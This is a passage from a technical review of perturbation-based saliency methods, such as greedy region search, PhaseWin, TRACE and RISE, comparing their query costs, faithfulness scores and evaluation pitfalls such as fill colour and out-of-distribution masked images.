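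LIMA reduces the number of tests by filling the order from both ends. After adding the best region to the top, it takes the eight lowest-scoring candidates from the same step, tests each with the regions already at the bottom, and places the worst one there. For 50 regions, the steps that fill the top require 50, 48, 46 and so on down to 10 tests, then 8, 7 and so on down to 1, for 666 in all. The 21 steps that fill the bottom add 8 tests each, bringing the total to 834.

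That is about a third fewer than 1,275. The count still grows with the square of n, and even for very large n the saving can't exceed half. The number of rounds stays at 50, because each downward step needs its own round. There is also a new risk that, in the picture with two dogs, the search could put a dog's head at the bottom before testing the head together with the body.

LIMA's map values also need careful interpretation. The first region gets a baseline value, and each later region gets the previous region's value minus the absolute change in the two-sided score when that later region is added. If a single region decides the prediction, adding the others doesn't change the score, so they all get the same value as the decisive one. The map is then flat, even though the order of the regions is still correct.

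An example in LIMA shows how a map that looks right can be unfaithful. For a picture of a clownfish, HSIC highlighted the fish more clearly than LIMA did, but the model, LanguageBind, didn't respond when those regions appeared. LIMA selected the fish together with some of its surroundings, and LanguageBind then recognised the fish.

### PhaseWin tests fewer candidates

Greedy search retests every remaining region after each addition, although most of them were poor candidates a step earlier. PhaseWin retests only the promising ones:

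1. Score all remaining regions and add the best one, called the anchor.
2. Put regions whose gain is above a set fraction of the anchor's gain on a shortlist. Discard those below a much smaller fraction, and leave the rest for the next phase.
3. Retest the leading candidates on the shortlist and add regions from it one at a time.
4. When the retested gains fall too far below the reference gain, start a new phase with another full scan.

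For example, if the anchor raises the score by 0.40 and the shortlist fraction is one half, only regions that raised it by at least 0.20 get a second test in that phase. PhaseWin uses fewer queries but hardly fewer rounds, because it still adds regions one at a time.

Gu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed window size, the number of evaluations is at most proportional to (q + 1)n, where q is the number of semantic parts in the image. This bound is linear in n if finer superpixels don't increase q. The proof assumes that the first visible region of each part adds most of that part's value and that further regions from the same part add little.

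This assumption fits poorly with the two-sided score. Suppose each part contains at least two regions, and the image is split so that each half has some of every part. If a single region gave nearly all of its part's value, each half would score close to the maximum, and the two scores would sum to almost twice the maximum. But the identity above means they sum to exactly the maximum if a fully hidden image scores zero. The supposedly small additions must therefore make up at least half of the total value. The theory would better suit a score based only on G(S).

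The measured savings don't depend on the theory. The table shows results for 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet images per network. The greedy counts are below 2,550 because the segmentation usually produced fewer than the 50 regions requested.

| Method | ViT-L/14 queries | Insertion | Deletion | ResNet-101 queries | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 5,000 | 0.636 | 0.316 | 5,000 | 0.608 | 0.243 |
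| HSIC | 1,536 | 0.676 | 0.262 | 1,536 | 0.613 | 0.223 |
| Greedy | 1,736 | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,744 | 0.793 | 0.145 |
| PhaseWin | 872 | 0.799 | 0.163 | 908 | 0.767 | 0.156 |

PhaseWin needed about half as many queries as greedy search, and its insertion score was about 0.025 lower. Both methods beat RISE by a wide margin, even though RISE used 5,000 masks. The larger budget matters because the LIMA comparison gave RISE only 500 masks and LIMA up to 1,660 queries.

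About 13% of the classification images accounted for most of the gap between PhaseWin and greedy search. In these images, a region's early score poorly predicted its later contribution. The reduction in queries also depends on the model. On COCO photographs, queries fell from 2,549 to 537 with the detector Grounding DINO, but only from 2,548 to 2,184 with Florence-2, another vision-language model that can locate objects. Florence-2's output on a sample image rose faster as more regions appeared, which suggests that its output depended on several of them together. In that case, a region's gain changes with every addition, so gains measured earlier are less useful.

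### TRACE samples whole masks

TRACE samples complete masks, each showing exactly k regions, instead of building a set one region at a time. It uses the cross-entropy method, a general technique from 1999 for searching large sets of combinations. Gu and colleagues used 64 superpixels and the following procedure:

1. Give every region i a weight parameter θᵢ = 0.
2. Draw 32 masks. For each mask, add an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to every θᵢ and show the k regions with the largest sums. This is equivalent to drawing regions one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to exp(θᵢ).
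3. Query the model on each mask and record the score for the target class.
4. Keep the seven best masks, called the elite, and let p̂ᵢ be the share of them that show region i.
5. Pull each share slightly towards its starting value: p̃ᵢ = 0.95 p̂ᵢ + 0.05 k/n
6. Update the parameters: θᵢ ← 0.3 θᵢ + 0.7 ln( p̃ᵢ / (1 − p̃ᵢ) )
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for five rounds in total, and return the best mask found in any round.

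The code also keeps θ between −8 and 8. The full search takes 160 queries in five rounds. TRACE scores masks by G(S) alone, so each mask needs only one query.

A small example shows how strong one update can be. Suppose an image has four regions, each mask shows two of them, and the model outputs 1 if regions 1 and 2 are both visible and 0 otherwise. The first round draws 12 masks, two of which show the correct pair. The elite consists of three masks (a fifth of 12, rounded up), so it also includes one that scored 0, say a mask showing regions 1 and 3.

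| Region | Share of elite p̂ | Smoothed share p̃ | New θ | Weight exp(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.975 | 2.56 | 12.99 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.658 | 0.46 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.342 | −0.46 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.025 | −2.56 | 0.08 |

The weights add up to 15.29. The next mask shows the correct pair if it draws region 1 and then 2, or 2 and then 1:

(12.99 / 15.29) · (1.58 / 2.29) + (1.58 / 15.29) · (12.99 / 13.70) = 0.69

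Before the update, this probability was one in six. Neither region 3 nor region 4 matters, but region 3 now has eight times the weight of region 4 because a mask that scored 0 happened to fill the last place.

TRACE doesn't need the importance weights that an adaptive version of RISE would. It returns one mask and the model's score for it, so it doesn't matter how often the sampler drew that mask. The smoothing keeps every region's probability above zero, so the sampler never permanently excludes a region.

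Five rounds leave little time to correct an early mistake, though. With k = 8 and 64 regions, an irrelevant region has about a 39% chance of appearing in none of the seven elite masks in the first round. Its weight then falls to about a tenth of the weight of a region that appeared in one of them. The same can happen to a relevant region if its partner was hidden. A random mask has only a 1.4% chance of showing a given pair of regions (8 × 7 / (64 × 63)), so the first round has a 36% chance of showing the pair together. Without adaptation, 160 masks would have an 89% chance of showing the pair, but only a 19% chance of showing a given group of three. Finding a larger group depends on the model responding to some of its members.

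### What the recovery result assumes

Gu and colleagues also calculated how likely TRACE is to find a good mask within its budget. Let pᵣ be the probability that a mask drawn in round r scores at least 80% as high as the best possible mask of that size. The chance of finding at least one such mask is then

1 − (1 − p₁)³² · (1 − p₂)³² · … · (1 − p₅)³²

If pᵣ stays at 0.5%, the chance is 55%. The chance rises to 88% if each update multiplies the odds of drawing a good mask by 1.5.

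To relate pᵣ to image content, they assumed that regions belong to semantic blocks, that showing more blocks never lowers the main part of the score, and that any remaining effects are small and positive. They also assumed that each update raises the odds of drawing regions from the right blocks, and that no single block takes all the added weight. If the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 and the right blocks start with 5% of the weight, the estimated chance of success is 75% when the evidence lies in two blocks, but below 10% when it lies in three.

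The result therefore shows how much a helpful update would improve the search, but it assumes that updates help. Real models also violate the assumption that adding blocks never hurts. When Chen and colleagues revealed images region by region to the model ImageBind, some additions lowered its response by more than 0.5, and this happened more often for images it had misclassified.

Experiments with different budgets could show whether the updates help. Gu and colleagues started a greedy ordering from TRACE's mask on 100 images with CLIP ViT-L/14. Greedy search alone scored 0.839 on insertion.

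| Masks per round | Rounds | Total masks | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 32 | 0.846 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 0.841 |
| 16 | 5 | 80 | 0.854 |
| 32 | 3 | 96 | 0.863 |
| 32 | 5 | 160 | 0.872 |
| 32 | 8 | 256 | 0.873 |
| 64 | 5 | 320 | 0.873 |

The results closely follow the total number of masks. The one-round run, which involves no adaptation, did slightly better than the run with 40 masks spread over five rounds, where each round has eight masks and an elite of only two. None of these runs draws 160 random masks in a single round and keeps the best one. That comparison would isolate the benefit of adaptive sampling and take little compute.

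### Better insertion but worse deletion

To order all the regions, Gu and colleagues rank those inside TRACE's mask greedily, keep the first few that together reach 80% of the mask's score, and use greedy search or PhaseWin to order the rest. They count the queries in both stages, but not those used afterwards to compute the insertion and deletion scores. They also tested CoPAIR, a non-random alternative to TRACE that groups neighbouring regions into coarse clusters and tests the clusters singly and in pairs. The results below are for correctly classified ImageNet images.

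| Method | CLIP RN101 queries | Insertion | Deletion | ResNet-101 queries | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4,080 | 0.668 | 0.046 | 4,080 | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 3,390 | 0.704 | 0.075 | 3,650 | 0.839 | 0.145 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 3,580 | 0.685 | 0.072 | 3,730 | 0.848 | 0.142 |
| PhaseWin | 1,790 | 0.569 | 0.050 | 1,750 | 0.804 | 0.148 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 1,760 | 0.638 | 0.075 | 1,520 | 0.821 | 0.158 |

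TRACE raised insertion but worsened deletion in every comparison. The insertion gain over greedy search was only 0.007 on ResNet-101, but it was larger on CLIP ViT-L/14, from 0.843 to 0.868. On CLIP RN101, CoPAIR had better insertion than TRACE with fewer queries.

Running TRACE first saves about a tenth of the queries that greedy search needs alone, because greedy search must still order most of the regions. If five of TRACE's eight regions stay at the front, 59 regions remain, and ordering them takes 59 × 60 = 3,540 queries. TRACE itself takes 160 queries and ranking its mask takes about 30, which brings the total to about 3,730. TRACE saves far more when the user needs only the mask.

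### Repairing wrong answers from vision-language models

Vision-language models generate a reply from an image and a text prompt. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extended greedy search to these models. (Its method, EAGLE, is unrelated to the LIME variant of the same name by Chugh and colleagues.) The method replaces the class score with the probability of chosen words in the reply, so one caption can have separate maps for "cat" and "banana". It requires access to those probabilities, but users normally get only the text.

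The search with 64 regions took between 3 and 13 minutes per example, while gradient-based methods took about a minute or less. But it used much less memory (18 gigabytes instead of 97 in one case) because it stores no gradients.

They also used it on hallucinations, where a model reports an object that isn't in the image or misses one that is. They took questions from RePOPE, a relabelled set of yes-or-no questions about objects, and kept those the model had answered wrongly. They then searched for regions that favour the correct answer. In one picture, LLaVA-1.5 had reported a snowboard because of a surfboard. In another, the model InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly covered by a fork, and hiding the head of the fork corrected the answer.

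"Repair" here means that the unchanged model gives the correct answer once some or most of the image is hidden. The search requires the correct answer in advance, so it can help diagnose an error but can't correct one for a user who doesn't already know the answer.

Gu and colleagues tested TRACE on the same task with two small open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B from 2023 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B from early 2025. Both are old by late 2026, and newer models may make different mistakes. TRACE left 10 of the 64 regions visible. The table compares TRACE's single mask with methods that rank all regions and can try many cut-off points. IGOS++ is gradient-based.

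| Method | Queries, Qwen / LLaVA | Qwen errors repaired | LLaVA errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGOS++ | not comparable | 72.59% | 70.33% |
| TRACE, single mask | 165 / 164 | 94.44% (255 of 270) | 96.00% (288 of 300) |
| PhaseWin | 2,061 / 1,708 | 99.63% | 99.00% |
| Greedy | 4,092 / 4,241 | 99.26% | 99.33% |

TRACE repaired almost as many errors as greedy search while using about a twenty-fifth of the queries, and it took 16 to 22 seconds per example. This large reduction in queries helps anyone who only wants a mask that changes the answer.

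The repair rate is weaker evidence that the mask explains the original error. TRACE chooses a mask that gives the correct answer a high probability, and the test then checks whether the model gives that answer. If each random mask had a 2% chance of correcting the answer, the best of 160 would succeed 1 − 0.98¹⁶⁰ = 96% of the time, without any adaptation. Some errors may also be easy to repair. If a model wrongly reports a snowboard, hiding most of the picture may change its answer to "no", whichever regions remain. Measuring the repair rates of a single random mask and of the best of 160 random masks would show how much of the result comes from finding the right regions.

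Using TRACE to choose the first regions in a complete ordering, then greedy search to order the rest, made little difference. On RePOPE with Qwen, the insertion score was 0.8055 for greedy search alone and 0.8045 with TRACE first. With LLaVA, adding TRACE raised the score from 0.768 to 0.786.

### What one mask leaves out

A mask that is sufficient for a prediction may be one of several. If either region A or region B is sufficient and k is 1, TRACE returns whichever it draws first, and the result does not show that the other would also work. This probably explains the worse deletion scores, as it did for ReX on the starfish. The two-sided greedy score penalises masks that leave another sufficient set among the hidden regions, but TRACE does not, because it scores only what is visible.

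Larger masks can cover more of the alternatives. On 500 images with CLIP RN101, increasing k from 8 to 20 improved the deletion score from 0.072 to 0.058 and left the insertion score almost unchanged.

The user has to choose k in advance, and a wrong choice changes the explanation. If two regions are enough and k is 8, the other six are unnecessary, but the mask alone doesn't show which two are decisive. A mask for a smaller k also isn't always contained in the mask for a larger k. Gu and colleagues compared the four highest-ranked regions of a six-region mask with a separate four-region mask of the same image, and on average only 43% of the regions matched. That is well above the 6% expected by chance, but more than half of the "most important four" can still change with a setting unrelated to the model. Some of the disagreement may come from equally good alternatives and some from the random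 search. Running TRACE several times with the same k would help distinguish these causes, and showing several different high-scoring masks would be more informative than showing only the best.

### Searching for what the test measures

Greedy search optimises almost the same quantity that the insertion metric measures. When the test hides regions in the same way as the search, it evaluates again the masks that the search picked for their high scores. RISE and HSIC don't have this advantage, and in the PhaseWin comparison their maps also had to be averaged over the superpixels that the searches used.

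Chen and colleagues showed that the objective directly affects the scores. They generated captions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ran the greedy search with one or both halves of the two-sided objective.

| Search objective | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Necessity only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |

Each half mainly improves the test it resembles. The sufficiency half accounts for nearly all of the insertion score, and the necessity half accounts for nearly all of the deletion score.

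The searches' lead mostly disappears on μFidelity, a measure they don't target. μFidelity is the correlation between the importance a map gives to a set of pixels and the fall in the model's output when those pixels are hidden. On CLIP ViT-L, LIMA scored 0.333 and RISE 0.324, although LIMA was far ahead in insertion. On ResNet-101, HSIC scored 0.581 and LIMA 0.420. Chen and colleagues object that μFidelity adds up the importance of separate regions, while a network's output isn't a simple sum of their effects. This is fair, since a search is supposed to find regions that work in combination, but it also means that μFidelity can't be used to confirm the large gains in insertion and deletion.

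## Cost and faithfulness of adaptive and fixed masks compared

It is hard to tell from published results whether adaptive masks give better maps than fixed masks for the same amount of computation. Some papers report the number of queries, while others report running time, which depends on the hardware. Quality scores also depend on choices such as the colour of the hidden pixels.

### Queries, rounds and waiting

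Four quantities describe what a saliency map costs: the number of queries, the number of rounds that have to wait for one another, the time spent choosing masks, and the wall-clock time that results. If round r has n_r queries and choosing them takes c_r seconds, the wall-clock time is

T = Σ ( c_r + t(n_r) )

where t(n) is the time the model needs for n images at once. A graphics card handles images in bulk much faster than singly. The table assumes a card that needs at least 10 milliseconds for any batch and 1 millisecond per image beyond that minimum, so one image takes 10 milliseconds and 256 take about a quarter of a second. The last column leaves out the time for choosing masks.

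| Method | Queries | Rounds | Work between rounds | Time in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 8,000 | 1 | none | 8.0 s |
| HSIC | 1,536 | 1 | none | 1.5 s |
| IASSA, 15 passes | about 3,200 | 15 | adjust the map, place new windows | 3.2 s |
| Gaussian-process search | 200 | 200 | refit, score all candidate squares | 2.0 s |
| HiPe | about 290 | 3 | apply the threshold | 0.3 s |
| Greedy search, 64 regions | 4,080 | 64 | pick the best region | 4.1 s |
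| TRACE, mask only | 160 | 5 | update 64 weights | 0.2 s |

Vasu and Long published no total for IASSA, so its count is an estimate that assumes the threshold keeps a fifth of the image. TRACE's row is not quite comparable with the others because TRACE returns one mask instead of a ranking of the whole image.

A fair comparison also needs rules for counting queries. Gu and colleagues store the score of every mask, so a mask that the search draws twice counts as one query. BOREx refines a map from another method, so its count should include the queries used to make that map. When a user wants RISE maps for ten classes, the count per map falls to 800, because one set of 8,000 queries serves all ten.

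### When 8,000 queries finish before 200

Suppose the Gaussian-process search takes 40 milliseconds to refit and choose each square. Each of its 200 rounds then takes 50 milliseconds including the model query, for a total of 10 seconds, while RISE finishes its 8,000 queries in 8 seconds. The search would be faster only if it took less than 30 milliseconds to choose each square. Four cards would cut RISE's time to 2 seconds but would not speed up the search, which sends one image at a time. The assumed 40 milliseconds is realistic, since Kikuchi and colleagues measured 9.26 seconds for BOREx's optimisation, not counting the starting map.

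A paid interface can reverse the ranking. If the provider charges $0.002 per image, answers in one second and accepts 600 requests a minute, RISE costs $16 and takes over 13 minutes, while the sequential search costs $0.40 and takes about three and a half. TRACE's 160 queries in five batches would cost $0.32 and take about 20 seconds. Without the limit on requests, RISE could again be the fastest, but it would still cost 40 times as much as the sequential search.

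Waiting also matters less when there are many images to explain, because the card can batch the next query from each of 256 separate searches. The 200 rounds then take 51 seconds of model time for all 256 images, or 0.2 seconds per image, compared with 8 seconds for RISE. Choosing squares, which takes 8 seconds per image, would then take up most of the time unless it also runs in parallel.

With a slow model, using fewer queries helps even on one's own hardware. Gu and colleagues measured 15.8 seconds for TRACE's roughly 165 queries with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, or about a tenth of a second per query. At that rate, 8,000 RISE masks would take nearly 13 minutes per answer. TRACE also needed 7.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 35.2 for the gradient-based IGOS++, or 18.4 after the researchers optimised it.

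### How many masks make a RISE map repeatable

The simplest alternative to an adaptive method is RISE with fewer masks, so it matters how quickly its maps deteriorate as the number of masks falls. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Aurora, a large weather-forecasting model. The score was a single number from the forecast, such as the average humidity over part of the Alps, and each mask replaced parts of one input field with a smoothed version. The study correlated maps made from two independent sets of masks. The average correlation was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024.

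They also report that "self-correlation" rose from about 0.30 to 1.00 at the largest number of masks. The final value suggests that they compared each partial map with the finished map from the same run, which correlates perfectly with itself by definition. Agreement between independent runs is more informative.

A simple model fits both of the published correlations. If a map is a stable pattern plus random error whose variance shrinks in proportion to the number of masks N, two independent maps should correlate by

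r = N / (N + c)

where c is the number of masks at which the pattern and the error are equally strong. A correlation of 0.68 at 1,024 masks gives c ≈ 480, and the formula then gives 0.06 at 32 masks, as measured. Extrapolated, it puts a correlation of 0.9 at about 4,300 masks and 0.95 at about 9,200. RISE's customary 8,000 would give 0.94.

These numbers probably don't carry over to ordinary RISE on photographs. The masks had 648 cells (18 by 36) instead of 49, and a finer grid needs more masks. Koprolin and colleagues also replaced RISE's average with a regression slope, which is the covariance of a pixel's visibility with the score, divided by the variance of its visibility. The slope removes the constant offset that adds noise to plain RISE maps, so that offset doesn't explain the low agreement at 32 masks. The diagnostics cover few cases and one setting, and Koprolin and colleagues call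 them preliminary.

Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, found that the consistency of RISE maps varied widely between images. They made three maps for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50, using 32,768 masks per map, about four times the usual number. Only 389 pictures gave three maps within the distance they allowed. However, they set that limit at the peak of the histogram of these same distances, so many pictures would be expected to exceed it. The result therefore supports much slower convergence on some images more strongly than it supports a 61% failure rate for RISE.

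One of the images whose maps did not converge showed several goldfish. With half the image visible, at least one fish almost always shows, so nearly every mask gets a high score and the scores carry little information. The maps did converge when each cell was visible only a tenth of the time. Consider a toy classifier that scores 1 if any of five fish is visible and 0 otherwise. Revealing one fish raises the average score by the probability that the other four are all hidden, which is 0.5⁴ = 0.06 when each fish is visible half the time and 0.9⁴ = 0.66 when each is visible a tenth of the time. A small pilot round could set the visible share for each image, a very modest form of adaptation that would need only two rounds.

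### Comparisons at equal budgets

Few experiments compare adaptive and fixed methods at the same number of queries. Chugh and colleagues gave LIME, BayesLIME and EAGLE 500 queries each, but EAGLE's rule for choosing masks doesn't use the model's scores, and the comparison measured stability instead of faithfulness. In the PhaseWin experiments with CLIP ViT-L/14, greedy search used only about 13% more queries than HSIC and had a much better insertion score. PhaseWin kept most of that advantage with half as many queries as greedy search. The number of queries therefore doesn't explain the search's advantage, though insertion is close to what the search optimises.

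Gu and colleagues' budget test for TRACE best isolates the effect of adaptive sampling, but none of its adaptive runs used the same number of masks as a random run. In the pair closest in size, 32 random masks did slightly better than 40 adaptive ones.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) shows how to match budgets when comparing gradient-based methods. It presented SEAMS, which uses gradients to find a small mask that preserves the model's output. The researchers gave SEAMS and an older method, Extremal Perturbations, 6,000 passes through the network each, and iGOS++ 92% as many. SEAMS took 49.4 seconds per image, Extremal Perturbations 40.4 and iGOS++ about 22. Methods that use a similar number of passes can therefore differ twofold in time.

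None of these experiments compares a sampler guided by the model's scores with a good fixed design at the same budget, using a measure of faithfulness that neither was built to optimise. The case for adaptive masks therefore rests on deletion, insertion and overlap with human outlines, each of which has its own biases.

### Images unlike any in the training data

Image classifiers are trained on whole photographs, so a photograph with half its area greyed out is unlike anything in the training set. The classifier's output on such an image may be poor evidence of how it handled the original. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites an extreme case in which a classifier of handwritten digits was 91% confident about an image of random noise. The problem affects both the saliency map and its faithfulness score, because the deletion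 and insertion tests also run the model on masked images. If the classifier's score falls when pixels are removed, the cause may be the lost evidence or the strange appearance of the remaining image. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) makes the same objection to removal tests in general.

Searches are probably more vulnerable than averages to masked images that the classifier scores wrongly. Suppose one masked image in a hundred scores 0.9 when it should score near zero, regardless of which parts of the image are visible. These errors raise RISE's average by about 0.009 everywhere, which hardly changes the map. A search that draws 160 random masks and keeps the best has an 80% chance of drawing at least one such mask, and it will return one if no correctly scored mask scores higher.

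Qiu and colleagues' remedy multiplies each score by an "inlier score" that estimates how much the masked image resembles the training data. If h is the highest similarity between the masked image's features and any class, the inlier score is

s = ( h − h_grey ) / ( h_original − h_grey )

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here h_original is the value for the intact picture and h_grey the value for a fully hidden one. RISE then weights each mask by s · f(I ⊙ M) instead of f(I ⊙ M) alone. They report clear improvements for RISE, occlusion and LIME.

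The correction needs a second network trained on the original data, which is data that users of a closed model may not have. As with IASSA, the weights may also favour whole objects. A masked image that still shows a whole dog looks more normal than one that shows half a dog, so it may get a higher weight even if the explained model used only the head.

### How the fill colour changes the ranking

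Every masking method must replace the hidden pixels with something. Brunke and colleagues tried black, grey, white, a heavy blur and RISE's usual choice, the colour that becomes zero after the network's preprocessing. In selected examples where RISE had converged, changing only the fill moved the importance from one part of the object to another, such as from a bird's left wing to its feet.

The fill also changed which method won when RISE and Grad-CAM were compared on pictures of flamingos by removing the most important pixels first. Grad-CAM won with the zero fill and RISE won with blur, although RISE had built its map with the zero fill. Matching the test's fill to the method's therefore does not always help the method. The examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often rankings reverse.

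Jia and colleagues found a reversal across 198 wafer maps per classifier. The white-box explainer was Grad-CAM for three of their four classifiers and attention rollout, which follows attention weights through the layers, for ViT-Tiny.

| Classifier and explainer | Deletion, zero fill (lower is better) | Deletion, blur fill |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
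| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

ViT-Tiny drops from first by a wide margin to third. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact cluster of defects leaves part of it recognisable, which penalises a saliency map that located the cluster precisely. They prefer zero as the fill value here because a wafer map already uses zero for the background.

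Photographs have no such natural value. In the same study, RISE did better than the white-box explainers on wafers but much worse on photographs of manufactured parts for three of the four classifiers. With ResNet18, RISE scored 0.886 and Grad-CAM 0.413 (lower is better), and finer mask grids didn't close the gap. The classifiers had to tell defective parts from good ones, and a blacked-out patch may look like a defect. If so, blacking out the real defect would leave the "defective" score high, and zero fill would be a poor way to build or test a map.

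### What ROAD corrects

One way to deal with unfamiliar images is to retrain the classifier on images with the important pixels removed, then measure its accuracy. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies a flaw in this method. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the test blanks out those pixels, but the retrained classifier can still get the answer from the position of the blank. Accuracy stays high, so the test gives the good map a low score.

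They separate the two sources of information with an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

C is the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling. I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and the bar means "given". The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third cancels the second only if the mask is hard to recognise in the filled image. With a constant fill, the mask can be recovered from the image, so the third term is zero and the test also measures all the information in the mask's shape.

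The leak was large. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained on the masks alone reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full images. Deletion and insertion don't retrain the classifier, so it can't learn to predict the class from the masks, though it may still react to odd mask shapes.

The ROAD (Remove and Debias) test makes the mask harder to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, the program solves the linked equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the averaging.

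Rong and colleagues ranked eight gradient-based methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once the least important. The two rankings had a correlation of about zero with a constant fill and about 0.6 with ROAD's fill. With ROAD's fill, retraining no longer changed the rankings much (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94), so ROAD skips it and takes under 1% of the time that evaluation with retraining takes.

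ROAD is likely to score compact maps better than scattered ones, even when both are equally faithful. If a map's top pixels are scattered, their neighbours remain and the averaging restores them almost perfectly, so removing them does little. If the top pixels form one solid block, the averaging can only produce a smooth patch. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) supports this with evidence that smoothing a finished map usually lowered the accuracy left after removal, which counts as an improvement, although smoothing adds no information about the model. Black-box methods use masks ranging from 14-pixel blocks to large superpixels, and that difference alone could affect their ranking.

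ROAD and simpler tests can also give conflicting results on whether more computation helps. When Trędowicz and colleagues increased SEAMS from 600 passes to 6,000, its score in a pixel-removal test improved from 64.9 to 68.3. But when ROAD kept only the top 10% of pixels, the model's confidence fell from 79.6% to 73.1%. They attribute the fall to the longer search, which produced a sparser mask that ranks fewer pixels.

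### Why localisation scores reward outlines

Pointing accuracy and overlap with human outlines are computed without querying the model, so they avoid testing it on strange images. But they penalise a map that correctly marks the background, as with the cars recognised by the road beneath them, or only part of an object. Suppose an animal fills 20% of the frame and the classifier uses only its head, which fills 4%. A perfectly faithful map has an IoU of 4/20 = 0.2 with the outline, while a map that traces the whole animal scores 1.0.

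Among the white-box maps for Jia and colleagues' photographs of defective parts, ViT-Tiny's had the best overlap with the marked defects (0.244, against 0.102 to 0.141 for the others) but the worst deletion score (0.770). Either the map found defects that the classifier didn't rely on, or the deletion test was misleading, and these scores alone don't show which.

Localisation scores are especially unreliable for comparing adaptive methods with fixed ones, because IASSA's second network and the superpixels in LIME and TRACE can improve a saliency map's overlap with the object without making the map more faithful to the classifier.

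### Grading a search by what it searched for

Greedy search optimises nearly the same quantity that insertion measures, which can inflate its insertion score. Suppose a model returns an unrelated random number between 0 and 1 for every mask, so that no region matters. With 50 regions, greedy search picks the highest of 50 random numbers, then the highest of 49, and so on. The highest of k such numbers averages k / (k + 1), so the insertion score comes to about 0.93. An order chosen without using the model's outputs averages 0.5. If the test uses a different fill from the search, the model returns new random numbers, and the greedy order also averages 0.5.

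Gu and colleagues regard the overlap between objective and test as a strength, and they consider search the right foundation because it "directly optimizes quantities aligned with faithfulness". If faithfulness means that the chosen regions restore the prediction, judging a search method by how well its regions do so is no more circular than judging a route planner by the length of its routes.

This reply is partly right, because a classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image. A high insertion score therefore shows that revealing these regions in this order on this background restores the model's prediction early. Missing an order that scores so much better is a real shortcoming of RISE. If a user wants a small part of the image that is enough to produce the label, the search optimises the right objective.

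The same score is problematic as evidence of what the model used in the original picture, because it measures the model's response to parts of that picture on a grey background. For the claim to hold, the regions should also matter under other fills and other masks, just as a trained model should work on data it hasn't seen. Insertion and deletion can also disagree, as when TRACE improved one and worsened the other, so neither fully captures faithfulness. The searches' weaker results on μFidelity are another reason for caution.

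Real classifiers are far more regular than the random model, and much of the searches' advantage in insertion may remain when the fill changes. Rerunning the test on the finished maps with another fill would show how much remains, and would take only about as many queries per image as there are regions.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair comparison uses the same model, fill, regions and total number of queries for adaptive and fixed masks. The better method may depend on the number of queries, so the test should cover several totals, such as 200, 1,000 and 4,000, and report the number of rounds and the running time in seconds for each. The fixed-mask baselines should be strong: HSIC; a version of RISE that subtracts the average over masks that hide the pixel; and, for methods that return a single mask, the best of an equal number of random masks.

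To isolate the effect of adaptation, the researchers could run each sampler a second time with its scores shuffled among the masks before every update. The shuffled version would make the same number of queries in the same number of rounds, and its masks would become just as concentrated, but in arbitrary places. It would still use the true scores to build its final map or pick its final mask. If the real sampler did better than the shuffled one, the improvement would come from using the scores to choose masks.

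Random methods need to be run with several seeds. Trędowicz and colleagues ran SEAMS with five seeds and found correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 between masks for the same network, compared with 0.27 to 0.33 between masks for two different networks. Without the same-network correlations, readers couldn't tell whether the low correlations between networks were due to noise. Methods should also be compared using paired differences on each image, since some images are hard for every method.

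The maps should be graded with perturbations that none of the methods used to build them. If the methods hide regions with grey, the test can use blur and ROAD's fill, with new random masks on a grid that doesn't line up with the methods' regions. If a method wins under one fill and loses under another, the paper should report both results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues more generally that attributions have meaning only relative to choices such as the reference image and the distribution of masks, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

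The strongest test would use models whose evidence is known. Petsiuk and colleagues showed how to arrange this by adding blue dots to pictures of fire hydrants. Researchers could train one classifier for which a single small mark decides the class, one that accepts either of two marks, and one that needs both. The last two matter because HiPe fails when either mark is enough, while a search that adds one region at a time can fail when both are necessary. The marks should lie in the background, so that a saliency map gets no credit for tracing the object. Training doesn't guarantee that the network relies on the marks, but researchers could confirm that it does by moving or erasing them.

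This comparison is practical for a small classifier. Testing four methods at three budgets, with five seeds and 200 images, takes about 21 million queries, or six hours on the card assumed above, plus the time to choose masks. With a vision-language model that takes a tenth of a second per query, the same queries would take 24 days.
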